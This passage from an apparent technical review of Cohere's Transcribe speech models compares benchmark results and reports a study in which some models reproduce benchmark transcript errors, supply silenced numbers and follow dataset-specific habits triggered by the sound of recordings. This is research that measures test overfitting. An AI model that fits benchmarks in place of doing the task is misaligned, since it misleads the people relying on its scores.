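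Fine-tuning left the size and basic design unchanged, and Cohere gives the same RTFx of 525. Cohere's documentation lists only Arabic and English for the fine-tuned model, fewer languages than for the March model. Cohere says it handles all major Arabic dialects, English spoken with an Arabic accent, and switching between the two languages. Like the March model, it provides no timestamps or speaker labels.

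In the leave-request example, Transcribe Arabic kept both English terms in Latin letters and made three errors, for a WER of 5.9 percent. Two of those errors came from writing the Arabic for "explain to me" as two words, where the reference has one. Whisper also kept the English terms, but rewrote much of the dialect as standard Arabic and had a WER of 51.2 percent.

For a broader test, Cohere used the Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard, which is separate from the Open ASR Leaderboard. Wang, Alhmoud and Alqurishi (2024), in *Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard*, set it up at the Saudi company Elm to compare open models across dialects. These were the word error rates in July, in percent:

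| Test set | Transcribe Arabic | March model | Meta OmniASR-LLM-7B | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADA (Saudi speech) | 37.47 | 60.11 | 41.61 | 55.96 |
| Common Voice (volunteers' recordings) | 5.82 | 8.17 | 9.75 | 17.83 |
| MASC, clean (web recordings) | 15.54 | 8.66 | 19.69 | 24.66 |
| MASC, noisy (web recordings) | 27.07 | 19.01 | 29.29 | 34.63 |
| MGB-2 (broadcasts, mostly standard Arabic) | 15.54 | 25.33 | 14.13 | 16.26 |
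| Casablanca (conversation in eight dialects) | 49.71 | 62.71 | 56.46 | 71.81 |
| Average, as published | 25.87 | 30.67 | 28.32 | 36.86 |

Transcribe Arabic had the lowest average of any open model. Its published average is 25.87 percent, but its six listed scores average 25.19 percent. This is probably a copying error, because 15.54 appears twice in the model's column and replacing one of them with 19.61 would give the published average. The model ranks first among open models with either average.

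The largest gain is on Saudi speech, where fine-tuning removed more than a third of the errors. On conversation in dialect, the fine-tuned model still makes about one error for every two words. On both MASC sets it is clearly worse than the March model it came from, and Cohere does not comment on this. The March model's error rate of 8.66 percent on the clean set is less than half of OmniASR's, which is surprising because it does so poorly on most of the other sets. Perhaps its original training data included similar recordings, and the new training weakened that advantage.

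Cohere also asked native speakers to rate transcripts from one to five for overall accuracy, faithfulness to the dialect and handling of English words. Transcribe Arabic scored higher than Whisper and the March model on all three, and evaluators preferred it to Whisper in 95.8 percent of direct comparisons. For English with an Arabic accent, they preferred it to the March model in 77.2 percent of cases but to Whisper in only 52.6 percent, a result Cohere calls broadly comparable. Cohere again does not report the number of evaluators or recordings, though a rate of 95.8 percent is unlikely to be chance even in a small sample.

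By 10 October another open model, Audar-ASR-V1-Turbo, was first on the Arabic leaderboard with 23.17 percent. Part of the difference between Audar and Transcribe Arabic could come from the scoring, because the leaderboard changed its rules on 27 July without rescoring earlier entries. For example, the Arabic word for "and" is a single letter that writers attach to the next word, and the new rules join the two if a transcript separates them.

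EchoNova AI, a competitor in Dubai that makes Arabic voice agents for customer service, reported a much less favourable result. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) compared EchoNova's model with 11 others on 120 hours of unpublished recordings in standard Arabic and eight dialects. Transcribe Arabic came last, with an overall WER of 29.11 percent. EchoNova's model came first with 11.69 percent, and the best of the other open-weight models, Jais-ASR, had 16.41 percent.

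| Variety | Transcribe Arabic | Whisper Large v3 | Jais-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 15.33 | 14.66 | 7.83 |
| Egyptian | 25.33 | 28.11 | 16.55 |
| Saudi | 31.32 | 31.11 | 21.06 |
| Omani | 40.09 | 33.93 | 22.65 |
| Kuwaiti | 41.54 | 31.02 | 19.84 |
| Syrian | 41.85 | 39.60 | 26.54 |
| Qatari | 44.02 | 31.95 | 20.32 |
| Emirati | 45.31 | 37.24 | 23.86 |
| Lebanese | 56.67 | 45.41 | 30.35 |

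EchoNova had an interest in the outcome, and its own model may have benefited from references that follow the company's transcription style, but that would not explain why Transcribe Arabic did worse than Whisper in eight of the nine varieties. Transcribe Arabic must often have left out whole words or written something quite different, because its CER was 19.41 percent, the highest of the 12 systems, while NVIDIA's Nemotron had 11.43 percent with nearly the same WER. Spelling differences are not a good explanation for this gap, since a variant spelling usually changes only a letter or two.

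Some of those differences may only be in formatting, since the scoring did not convert digits into number words. But Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 also writes numbers as digits, and it came second with 13.51 percent. Removing long repetitions from Cohere Transcribe's output changed its WER by only 0.01 points, so the model did not get stuck repeating itself.

Differences in the recordings may partly explain why these results conflict with Cohere's 95.8 percent. Cohere's published examples are long workplace requests full of English terms, the kind of speech it trained the model on, while EchoNova's clips average eight seconds. Khaled and colleagues have released 20 hours of their recordings, with reference transcripts and scoring code, so others can repeat that part of the test. Cohere has not released the recordings or individual ratings from its human comparison.

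## Tests on private, distant and noisy recordings

A model can get a low error rate on a public test set because it transcribes that kind of speech well or because its developer fitted it to the test. Fitting can happen without cheating, because developers train many versions of a model and luck accounts for some of the differences between their scores. If 20 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about 0.03 points, the best one will score about 0.06 points better than the average. A developer who picks that version gains more than the 0.05 points by which Transcribe led Zoom in March.

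Held-out data, which developers can neither see nor train on, remove this advantage because developers can't choose a version of their model using scores they haven't seen. A model can still benefit from training on similar recordings.

### The private track of the Open ASR Leaderboard

On 6 May 2026 Hugging Face added 11 private English test sets to the leaderboard. Seven come from Appen and four from DataoceanAI, two companies that supply speech recordings to AI developers. Six of the sets have a total of 10.3 hours of people reading from a script, and the other five have a total of 19.4 hours of conversation. The speakers have American, Australian, British, Canadian or Indian accents.

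Hugging Face runs the models on these sets itself and publishes only averages: one overall, one each for scripted and conversational speech, and one each for American and non-American accents. It withholds the scores for individual sets so that developers can't tune a model to one company's recordings or to one accent. The overall average gives Appen and DataoceanAI equal weight, although DataoceanAI supplied almost twice as many hours.

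The default ranking excludes the private sets. Visitors can include them, which adds a scripted and a conversational score to the public ones. A separate column shows how many places each model gains or loses.

Appen (2026) reports that in May, Zoom Scribe v1 rose from fourth place to first in the ranking with an average of 6.24 percent, and IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B dropped from first to second. Transcribe had been second, so it fell to third at best. On the private sets alone, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B led with 8.46 percent, followed by AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro with 8.81 and Zoom with 9.12, so Transcribe was fourth at best.

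Neither company's announcement gives Transcribe's private scores, but the combined ranking sets a lower limit. Suppose the combined average counts the eight public and two private scores equally. Transcribe ranked below Zoom, so its ten scores must add up to at least 62.4. Its public scores add up to 43.38, and therefore:

average of its two private scores ≥ (62.4 − 43.38) / 2 ≈ 9.5 percent

That is at least 75 percent above its public average. Most of the increase must come from harder recordings, because Zoom's error rate also rises, from 5.47 percent to about 9.3 percent by the same calculation. The Zoom result is close to the 9.12 percent that Appen lists under a slightly different weighting, so the assumption of equal weights is probably right.

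The changes in rank are weak evidence for Appen's claim that some models' public scores overstate how well they generalise. Transcribe's public lead over Zoom's model was so small that two extra scores can reverse it even if neither company fitted its model to a test. The private sets also contain a different mixture of speech, and Zoom's model may be better at informal conversation or Indian English.

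Wei Chu, a researcher at the company Olewave, raised another problem in a comment on Hugging Face's announcement. Appen and DataoceanAI both sell training data to developers of speech recognition, so a customer's model may have learned from recordings much like those in the test. Hugging Face agreed that this called for caution and said it was why the default ranking leaves out the private sets. It had also asked both companies not to supply the test recordings to clients, and it argued that using two suppliers offsets the advantage of buying from one.

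The balance fails if a developer buys from both suppliers, which a large company can easily afford. Cohere has not published its training sources, so outsiders can't tell whether Transcribe had this advantage or competed against models that did.

### Accents, emotion and background sound

Hume AI, a company that develops voice AI and sells evaluations of it, published a broader test in July 2026. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, compared 40 speech recognition systems, none of them Hume's own, on four private English datasets:

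- 230 clips from online videos, ten for each of 23 accents
- 620 clips from online videos, covering 15 categories of emotion
- 460 clips from online videos, 315 with background noise and 145 with music
- 15.4 hours of natural conversation between two people

At least three people checked and corrected a machine-made transcript of each clip. The scoring follows the Open ASR Leaderboard's rules, so differences in text normalisation can't explain why the two rankings differ.

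These datasets are less securely held out than the ones from Appen and DataoceanAI. Hume keeps its selection of clips and its corrected transcripts private, but anyone can download the videos, so Transcribe or its rivals may have been trained on some of the same audio with different transcripts.

Transcribe had one of the ten lowest average error rates. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 had the lowest, at 6.72 percent, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the best open model, at 7.43 percent. Transcribe had beaten both on the public English average in March.

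Ayllon and colleagues report Transcribe's score for only one condition, speech over music, where its WER was 3.96 percent. For the other conditions, they give the range across the ten leading models, which indicates Transcribe's WER approximately.

| Condition | Lowest WER in the leading ten | Highest WER in the leading ten |
|---|---|---|
| Native English accents | 4.38% | 6.96% |
| English as a second language, such as Indian or Nigerian | 6.58% | 12.96% |
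| Sad, bored or anxious speech | 7.72% | 11.83% |
| Speech over music | 2.63% | 3.96% (Transcribe) |
| Speech over noise | 12.46% | 19.51% |
| Conversation | 6.45% | 8.76% |

Transcribe's score with music is its worst of the ten, but the gap to ElevenLabs is small in absolute terms. If the music clips are as long as the noise clips, they last about 13 minutes in total and contain some 1,900 words, so ElevenLabs leads by about 25 words. The median for all the systems was 4.84 percent, so Transcribe still did better than most.

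Transcribe's error rate over noise lies between 12.46 and 19.51 percent, three to five times its rate over music. The noise clips include traffic, crowds and busy restaurants. Ayllon and colleagues blame the background voices in particular, because these are also speech and a model can't filter them out as a different kind of sound.

That explanation fits Transcribe's training, in which Cohere added only non-speech noise. Separate scores for background voices and other noise would test the explanation, but Hume combines them.

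All ten leading systems had error rates 3.25 to 5.14 percentage points higher when speakers were excited, amused or laughing than when they were angry or afraid. Ayllon and colleagues suspect that training data contain too little joyful speech. This difference is large enough to matter to a company that transcribes sales calls or informal interviews, although the emotion dataset has only about 50 minutes of audio.

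On conversational speech, Qwen3-ASR had the lowest error rate at 6.45 percent, followed by Google's Chirp 3 at 7.05 and ElevenLabs at 7.32. Transcribe was outside the top three, so its error rate was higher than 7.32 percent. Ayllon and colleagues point out that Qwen3-ASR, Canary Qwen and Chirp 3 all combine sound recognition with a language model, which they think helps with false starts and loose grammar. If so, Cohere gave up some accuracy on conversation when it chose a small decoder.

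On the AMI meetings, which are also spontaneous speech, Transcribe instead made fewer errors than Qwen3-ASR. Its style of transcription may account for part of that lead, but Hume's test doesn't show whether it does. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the decoder, because the systems also differ in size and training data.

### Speech from across the room

A microphone on a conference table picks up each voice together with its echoes and the noise of the room. *Beyond the Lab* (Pind, 2026) reports a comparison by George Saon of IBM Research, who tested models on the same AMI speech recorded by close and distant microphones. The models made 2.5 to 4 times as many errors on the distant recordings. If Transcribe's 8.15 percent error rate on AMI comes from close microphones and the model follows this pattern, its error rate on distant recordings would be between 20 and 33 percent.

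Pind is the chief executive of Treble Technologies, an Icelandic company that simulates acoustics. In June 2026 Treble and Hugging Face launched the Far-Field ASR Leaderboard (FFASR) to measure this effect in a controlled way. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team made the recordings. Fifteen people, 13 of them non-native speakers of English, read sentences in a chamber without echoes. After discarding faulty recordings, the team had 889 left.

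Treble then computed room impulse responses for 14 furnished rooms. A room impulse response is the sound that would reach a microphone from a single sharp click, including every echo. Combining it with a clean recording gives the sound of that sentence in that room:

y = h_s ∗ s + Σ_k h_k ∗ n_k + d

Here s is the clean speech, n_k is a noise source, h_s and h_k are the room's responses from the positions of the speaker and the noise source, and d is the microphone's own hiss. The symbol ∗ is convolution, which replaces each instant of the sound with a scaled copy of the response and adds up the copies. The same speakers appear in every condition, so a change in error rate comes from the acoustics.

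| Condition | Signal-to-noise ratio | Mean WER | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no echo | | 4.4% | 3.8–5.4% |
| In a room, little noise | 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7–15.1% |
| In a room, moderate noise | 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9–29.5% |
| In a room, strong noise | −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4–57.0% |

These results cover the 15 leading systems as a group, with no separate figures for Transcribe. They show that scores on speech from close microphones predict little about performance in harder conditions. Systems within 1.6 points of each other on clean speech were almost 29 points apart in strong noise. Cohere's Julian Mack said at a webinar about the leaderboard that the best models have become hard to tell apart on speech from close microphones.

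Treble runs each model on the hidden recordings itself, and the leaderboard excludes commercial services because testing them would mean sending them the audio. Treble can test Transcribe because its weights are public, but the leaderboard can't show whether ElevenLabs or Zoom transcribes speech in a large room more accurately.

Saini and colleagues checked their simulation against real measurements in one office, with bare walls, with furniture and with sound-absorbing panels. Simulated speech gave error rates 1.3 points lower on average, but the difference ranged from 2.8 points lower to 2.5 points higher, depending on the system. A gap of two or three points between models could therefore disappear or reverse in a real room. The recordings also have only one main speaker. *FFASR Leaderboard*, a summary of the project, lists plans to add overlapping speakers, groups of microphones and echo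 cancellation, all three of which are often found in conference rooms.

CHiME-6 comes closer to a real meeting. It consists of recordings of dinner parties, where several people talk and the microphones are at a distance. GeekRadar reports Cohere's own results for the March model and its two successors:

| Model | Seven public English sets | CHiME-6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, March | 6.26% | 16.02% | 2.6 |
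| Transcribe 2 | 4.39% | 13.26% | 3.0 |
| Transcribe 2 Nano | 5.22% | 14.92% | 2.9 |

The March model gets about one word in six wrong (16.02 percent), or roughly 1,440 errors in an hour of continuous speech. A reader could follow the conversation but would have to check any name, number or decision against the recording.

The successors improved less on CHiME-6, a set of dinner-party recordings, than on the seven public sets. Transcribe 2 makes 30 percent fewer errors than the March model on average across the public sets, but only 17 percent fewer on CHiME-6. For Nano, the reductions are 17 and 7 percent. Upgrading will probably help less with recordings of a room made with one microphone than it does on the public sets.

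CHiME-6 tests distant speech, but it is public, so models could have been trained on its recordings. GeekRadar lists no competitors' scores, so the figures don't show whether Transcribe handles distant speech better or worse than other models.

### How the rankings compare

| Test | Leader | Transcribe's WER | Transcribe's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public English sets, May | Granite Speech 4.1 2B, 5.33% | 5.42% | 2nd |
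| Public and private sets combined | Zoom Scribe v1, 6.24% | at least 6.24% | 3rd or lower |
| Private sets alone | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 8.46% | at least 9.12% | 4th or lower |
| RW-Voice-EQ, average of four datasets | ElevenLabs Scribe v2, 6.72% | above 7.43% | 3rd to 10th |

Transcribe compares less well with its rivals in both tests that use private data, but the drop isn't severe. Its place in the top ten of 40 systems, several of them commercial services, makes it unlikely that its public score is mostly an artefact. Among its rivals, Qwen3-ASR gains most clearly. It was 0.33 points behind Transcribe on the public average in March but ahead in both private comparisons.

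Cohere may have fitted Transcribe more closely to the public sets than Alibaba fitted Qwen3-ASR, or Qwen3-ASR may be better at the accents and conversations in the private sets. Neither test can distinguish between these explanations, because the private recordings also contain different kinds of speech from the public ones. A private set of new earnings calls or audiobooks, matched to the public ones, would distinguish between them better, as would checking whether a model reproduces errors in the public reference transcripts.

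## Tests of whether models have learned the benchmark's own mistakes

Private recordings can show that a model does worse on unfamiliar speech, but not whether its developer fitted it to the public tests. In August 2026, Hume AI, the company behind RW-Voice-EQ Bench, looked for direct signs of fitting. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) tested Transcribe and ten other open models on cases where the audio doesn't support the benchmark's answer.

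Benchmark optimisation is a gain in score that comes from features of the test set rather than from better transcription. Hugging Face, which calls it "benchmaxxing", says developers can do this by using the public test recordings themselves or by looking for training data that closely resemble them. Only the first is cheating, but both can make a score a poor guide to how a model handles other recordings.

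The word error rate (WER) can't distinguish real improvements from gains made by fitting a model to the test, because every match with the reference transcript improves the score. The difference shows where the reference is wrong, because a model fitted to the test reproduces the mistake and scores better than one that writes down what the speaker said.

### Repeating errors in the transcripts

The main test uses VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches, because its reference transcripts contain many errors. Lebryk and colleagues ran four speech models over the recordings and flagged every place where all four disagreed with the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 errors in 745 clips, or 40 percent of the test set. The reference had a wrong word in 586 cases, left out a spoken word in 441, and added a word in 86.

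All four models can make the same mistake, so the team compared a subset of the flagged errors with human corrections made for the testing company Artificial Analysis. Those corrections included 93 percent of that subset. The team then counted how often each model produced the faulty version instead of the correct one. It also tested the four panel models, scoring each only on errors that the other three had flagged.

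| Model | Flagged errors repeated | Human-corrected errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 52% |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 41% |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21% | 42% |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21% | 39% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 38% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18% | 38% |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B (panel) | 9% | 19% |
| Moonshine Streaming (panel) | 6% | 14% |
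| Voxtral Mini 3B (panel) | 4% | 9% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B (panel) | 3% | 7% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 2% | 8% |

Transcribe repeated more errors than any other model, about 338 of the 1,113, or 30 percent. Mistakes by the panel can't explain that, because even if the reference was right in all of the unconfirmed 7 percent and Transcribe matched every one, its rate on the rest would be 25 percent. Whisper had the lowest rate and was not on the panel, so a model didn't need to be on it to do well.

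The rates in the last column are higher for every model. The human corrections that the panel missed were mostly formatting changes, and a model can easily match a transcriber's formatting without getting any words wrong. The first column is therefore the better measure of fitting.

The six models that repeated the most reference errors also had the six lowest VoxPopuli error rates on the leaderboard in June, between 5.4 and 5.8 percent. Every model with a rate of 6.5 percent or more repeated at most a tenth of the reference errors. Part of this link is automatic, because repeating a faulty reference lowers the error rate. The flagged errors affect about 3 percent of the words, so repeating 20 percentage points more of them lowers a model's error rate by roughly 0.6 points, which is most of the gap between the two groups.

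### "Thank you, Mr President"

One clip in the test begins with a speaker saying "Thank you, Mr President" before complaining that a procedure is not secret. The 16-word reference transcript leaves out "Thank you", so a perfect transcript has two insertions and a WER of 12.5 percent, while one that drops those two words scores zero.

Lebryk and colleagues gave the models the original clip and three synthetic versions of the full sentence. "Thank you" is audible in all four.

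| Voice | Models that dropped "Thank you" | Transcribe |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 6 of 11 | dropped it |
| Clone of the same speaker's voice | 5 of 11 | dropped it |
| Clone of a newly recorded parliamentary speaker | 1 of 11 | kept it |
| Generic synthetic voice | none | kept it |

Transcribe can evidently recognise the words, because it wrote them when another voice spoke the same sentence. It still dropped them when transcribing the clone, which was a new recording, so it was doing more than replaying a transcript stored for the original. Something in the sound of the original speaker's voice or microphone was enough to make it drop the words.

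VoxPopuli's transcripts regularly leave out opening courtesies like this one, probably because they derive from an edited official record. In a group of clips with this kind of opening, Transcribe never included the courtesy when given the whole clip, but included it 94 percent of the time when given only the opening words. Whisper included it every time in both conditions.

### Numbers that the recording no longer contains

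The second test removes a word from the audio instead of relying on mistakes in the text. Lebryk and colleagues located a spoken number using a program that matches words to times in a recording, then replaced the number with silence. They also silenced 120 milliseconds on each side, in case the timing was slightly off, and all other mentions of the same number in the clip. A model that transcribes faithfully should leave a gap or write something else, and should rarely produce the exact number.

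Transcribe supplied the silenced number in 27 percent of the VoxPopuli cases. Some of these could be good guesses, so the team also scored 62 numbers that the models gave a low probability from the surrounding text alone. On these, Transcribe's rate rose to 36 percent, or about 22 numbers. Canary Qwen supplied 24 percent, Qwen3-ASR and Kimi-Audio 7 percent each, and Moonshine none. The sample is small, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between Transcribe and the lowest-scoring models. On LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, the models' highest rates were about 40 percent.

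To separate the influence of the sound from that of the text, the team computed a measure called audio lift:

λ(r) = [log p(r | x) − log p(r | x₀)] / number of characters in r

r is the silenced number, x is the clip with only that number silenced, and x₀ is the clip with all its sound removed. In both cases the model also receives the surrounding words of the reference transcript. A positive λ means that the rest of the recording made the number more probable than the text alone did. This can happen for a good reason, because the model receives the audio on both sides of the gap. The team therefore compared the same 115 sentences in different voices.

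| Voice | Audio lift, Transcribe | Audio lift, Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 1.52 | 0.70 |
| Clone of a speaker from the test set | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| Clone of a newly recorded parliamentary speaker | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Generic synthetic voice | 0.54 | 1.01 |

Transcribe's lift falls steadily as the voice becomes less like the benchmark's, even though the sentences stay the same. The first and last rows differ by 0.98 per character on a logarithmic scale, so for a four-character number, the right answer is about 50 times as probable in the original recording as in the generic voice.

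Echo in the parliament's chamber, which might carry a trace of the number past the silenced stretch, does not seem to explain the lift. It would help a model only on the original recordings, and Whisper's lift is lowest on those. Among the clones, which contain no trace of the original sound, Transcribe's lift was still higher for speakers from the test set than for new ones.

In a clip about a vote on the 2011 draft budget, Lebryk and colleagues silenced the year, and one of the 11 models still wrote "2011". This is weak evidence that the model had learned the benchmark, because a year often comes before "draft budget" and only a few years are likely. The same clip contains a much better example. The speaker clearly mentions more than 1,600 amendments, but the reference transcript has "more than 1 amendments". Transcribe and Phi-4 wrote exactly that, and Canary Qwen and Parakeet wrote "more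 than one amendments". The models are unlikely to have guessed such an ungrammatical phrase, and the recording contradicts it.

### Choosing the spelling that each test expects

The third test involves two spellings that sound the same and are both correct. VoxPopuli's references always have "Mr", while LibriSpeech's have "Mister". A model that always uses the same spelling will match only one collection, so the team measured a switch rate, the lower of a model's two success rates. If a model writes "Mr" in 95 percent of the VoxPopuli cases and "Mister" in 90 percent of the LibriSpeech cases, its switch rate is 90 percent. A model that always writes "Mr" scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 50 percent.

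Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50 percent, and some reached about 90. They must have detected the kind of recording from its sound or wording. Whisper never wrote "Mister".

A harder version of the test uses only LibriSpeech, where some references have the old spelling "any one" and others have "anyone". Eight of the 11 models had switch rates above 50 percent. Six models wrote "any one" in a sentence ending "we should not shoot any one", but only two did so in a sentence whose reference has "anyone".

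This is the mildest of the three behaviours. A human transcriber would also write "Mr" in a parliamentary record and might choose "any one" for an old novel, based on the style of the sentence. A mismatch between "Mr" and "Mister" doesn't affect the leaderboard, because the Whisper-style normalisation turns both into "mister" before scoring, but a mismatch between "any one" and "anyone" counts as two errors.

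### Turning the behaviour on and off

The clip with the cloned voices suggests that something in a recording triggers the model to follow the benchmark's habits. Lebryk and colleagues looked for this trigger by changing the recordings and counting how many of the 1,113 reference errors each model still repeated.

First they cut each clip down to the disputed words, plus one word on either side and a quarter of a second of margin. Then they took the full clips and appended a short silence followed by eight seconds of ordinary conversation. The last column of the table covers a change inside the model, explained below.

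| Model | Full clip | Short extract | Conversation appended | Internal signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21% | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21% | 12% | 3% | – |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 9% | 5% | 20% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18% | 8% | 6% | 1% |
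| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 2% | 5% | 2% | – |

Appending the conversation removed four fifths of Transcribe's repeated errors, even though it is unrelated to the disputed words, which come earlier and stay unchanged. Appending another VoxPopuli recording made no difference, so the extra length was not the cause. Sound at the end of a clip can change the transcript of the beginning because Transcribe's encoder compares every frame with every other.

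The short extracts had a weaker effect, but Transcribe still repeated 13 percent of the errors, compared with 5 percent for Whisper. In some cases, about a second of audio may be enough for Transcribe to recognise the style of recording.

The trigger also worked in the other direction, though less strongly. The team took synthetic clips in the voices of new parliamentary speakers, which Transcribe mostly transcribed correctly, and appended eight seconds of VoxPopuli audio. Transcribe then repeated 6.6 percentage points more of the reference errors than it did with ordinary speech appended. With a generic voice, the increase was only 1.5 points. VoxPopuli audio at the end of a clip therefore helps trigger the errors, but the main voice also has to be fairly similar to those in VoxPopuli.

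Adding noise to the recordings did not reduce the share of the benchmark's errors that Transcribe repeated. It repeated 29 percent at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the same as on the clean recordings in that comparison, and 26 percent with added echo. Canary Qwen's share fell from 22 to 3 percent with the same noise. Cohere trained Transcribe on noisy speech, which may be why it can still recognise the recordings. Making a new test by adding noise to an old public one would therefore not solve the problem.

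The team collected speeches from June 2026, after all the models had been trained, and paired them with transcripts made by VoxPopuli's original method, which produced the same kinds of error. Transcribe repeated 12 percent of these errors, compared with 30 percent in the public test. Kimi-Audio repeated 14 percent and Voxtral Mini 13 percent, although both had very low rates on the old recordings. Transcribe's rate is thus normal on new parliamentary speech and unusually high only on the public benchmark.

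### What happens in the encoder and the decoder

A missing "Thank you" could mean that the encoder lost the words or that the decoder ignored them. Lebryk and colleagues distinguished the two by activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces part of a model's internal numbers and watches what happens to the output:

1. They chose errors that a model repeated on the full clip but not on the short extract.
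2. They ran the encoder on the extract and kept the frames for the disputed words. These frames are free of influence from the rest of the clip.
3. They ran the encoder on the full clip and put the clean frames in place of the original ones.
4. They let the decoder write the transcript from this mixture.

When the reference included a word that nobody spoke, clean frames often removed the word from the transcript, apparently because the encoder had already put a sign of it into the original frames. But clean frames never restored a spoken word that the reference left out. The decoder received a good representation of "Thank you" and skipped it, presumably because the other frames still marked the clip as VoxPopuli.

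Another experiment left the frames unchanged but let the decoder attend only to those for the opening courtesy. Transcribe then wrote the courtesy in 26 percent of cases, compared with 94 percent when it received only that piece of audio. The encoder mixes information from the whole clip into every frame, so even the frames for "Thank you" probably carry some of the signal that leads the decoder to drop it. Phi-4 wrote the courtesy in 89 percent of cases under the same restriction, so in that model the error arises almost entirely in the decoder.

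The last experiment tried to find the signal itself. The team took 22 new parliamentary clips and made two versions of each, one followed by five seconds of VoxPopuli and the other by five seconds of an audiobook. They averaged the encoder's internal numbers over the shared part of the clip only, and subtracted:

d = mean(h with VoxPopuli appended) − mean(h with audiobook appended)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents a frame at one layer of the encoder, and d is a direction in the space of such lists. Because the shared part is identical, d captures what the encoder adds to a frame when there is VoxPopuli sound nearby. To remove it, the team subtracted from every frame the part that points along d:

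h′ = h − (h · d̂) d̂

with d̂ as d scaled to length one. In Transcribe they did this at layer 37, which incidentally rules out the count of 33 encoder blocks that one conversion of the model lists.

This single change corrected 88 percent of the reference errors that Transcribe had repeated, 303 in all, and introduced at most 11 new ones. Removing a random direction had no effect. For the models where removal worked well, WER fell by 25 to 40 percent against corrected transcripts and rose against the faulty originals. Transcribe also supplied fewer silenced numbers. In a set of 157 clips, it no longer supplied ten that it had supplied before, but it did supply two new ones.

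Adding the direction to clips in a generic voice had a smaller effect, raising Transcribe's rate of repeated errors from 1.6 to 7.2 percent. The direction is therefore needed for most of the behaviour but can't produce all of it alone. Removing the corresponding direction in Phi-4 changed nothing, which fits the evidence that its decoder is responsible for the behaviour.

This is partly reassuring for someone with ordinary recordings. Transcribe can still recognise "Thank you", but it has learned to identify a certain kind of recording and follow the transcription habits that go with it. This raises its score on VoxPopuli without doing much harm elsewhere.

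### How a model could learn this

None of these experiments proves that Cohere trained Transcribe on the test recordings. VoxPopuli has an official training portion that any developer may use. It comes from the same source as the test, and its transcripts have the same style and kinds of error. A model trained on it would learn to drop opening courtesies in speeches that sound like VoxPopuli. It might even learn to write "more than 1 amendments". The official text may have had "1 600" with a space, and a program that kept only the first part would have cut short other large numbers in the training portion too.

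The low rates for Whisper support this explanation. OpenAI trained the original Whisper without the training portions of the public benchmarks it was tested on, so it had little chance to learn those habits. The amount of other data may also matter. Lebryk and colleagues note that most models with high rates had less than a million hours of training audio, while Qwen3-ASR had 40 million. A public dataset of a given size would be 80 times as large a share of Transcribe's 500,000 hours as of Qwen3-ASR's.

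Recognising individual speakers from the official training portion can't be the main cause of the repeated errors. Forty percent of the speakers in the test also appear in the training portion as Hugging Face distributes it. If models repeated errors because they recognised these voices, they should repeat a larger share of the errors for these speakers than for the rest. The six models with high rates repeated 22 percent of the errors for the shared speakers and 26 percent for the others.

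That result leaves two explanations open. Transcribe may have learned the general sound of the collection, such as its microphones, rooms and file compression, which recordings from 2026 may not match. Or some of the test recordings may have been in its training data. Testing the model on cloned voices of people who appear only in the training portion would help to decide between them. If those voices set off the behaviour as strongly as the test speakers' voices do, the official training data would be enough to explain it.

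The silenced numbers are the hardest part to explain by style. A model can learn from habit to drop "Thank you", but not that a speaker said 50 rather than 60. Still, several members of a parliament may quote the same figure in one debate, and their speeches could be split between the training and test data. A model could then link a subject with a number without having trained on the test clip. Lebryk and colleagues did not check for this.

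Some speech recognisers contain a language model that may have been trained on web pages containing the test transcripts. This kind of leak is unlikely for Transcribe because Cohere trained the model's decoder from scratch on transcribed audio.

A developer who keeps the version of a model with the best public score will tend to favour versions that repeat mistakes in the reference transcripts, even without intending it. In their August paper, Lebryk and colleagues list this as a possible cause, along with leaked data and memorisation, and say they don't yet understand how the behaviour arises in training. Ayllon and colleagues had described an early version of the same tests in July as evidence of memorisation, but the experiments in the August paper support its more cautious interpretation.

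A model could pass the overlap check that Cohere reports and still behave in this way if it learned the habits from VoxPopuli's official training portion. Cohere could largely settle the question by saying whether it used that portion, or by training a small model without it. Cohere does not appear to have replied publicly to the study.

Hume has a commercial interest in the result because it sells evaluations of voice AI and its paper recommends private test sets, which Hume produces. But Hume did not enter a speech recogniser of its own, and Lebryk and colleagues wrote their public summary with Eric Bezzam of Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard they criticise. Being able to rerun the tests matters more than who paid for them, and sceptics can do so because VoxPopuli and all 11 models are public and Lebryk and colleagues have published their scripts and the models' raw transcripts.

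### What it means for the ranking

A rough calculation shows how much the repeated errors helped Transcribe in March. Suppose it had repeated 2 percent of the faulty words, like Whisper, instead of 30 percent:

0.28 × 3 percent of words ≈ 0.84 points on VoxPopuli

0.84 / 8 test sets ≈ 0.11 points on the average

With the adjustment, Transcribe's average would rise from 5.42 to 5.53 percent, and Canary Qwen's from 5.63 to 5.71. The average for Granite 4.0 1B Speech would rise from 5.52 to 5.59 if it behaved like the newer Granite in the study. Transcribe would stay ahead of both because the same tendency had improved their scores too.

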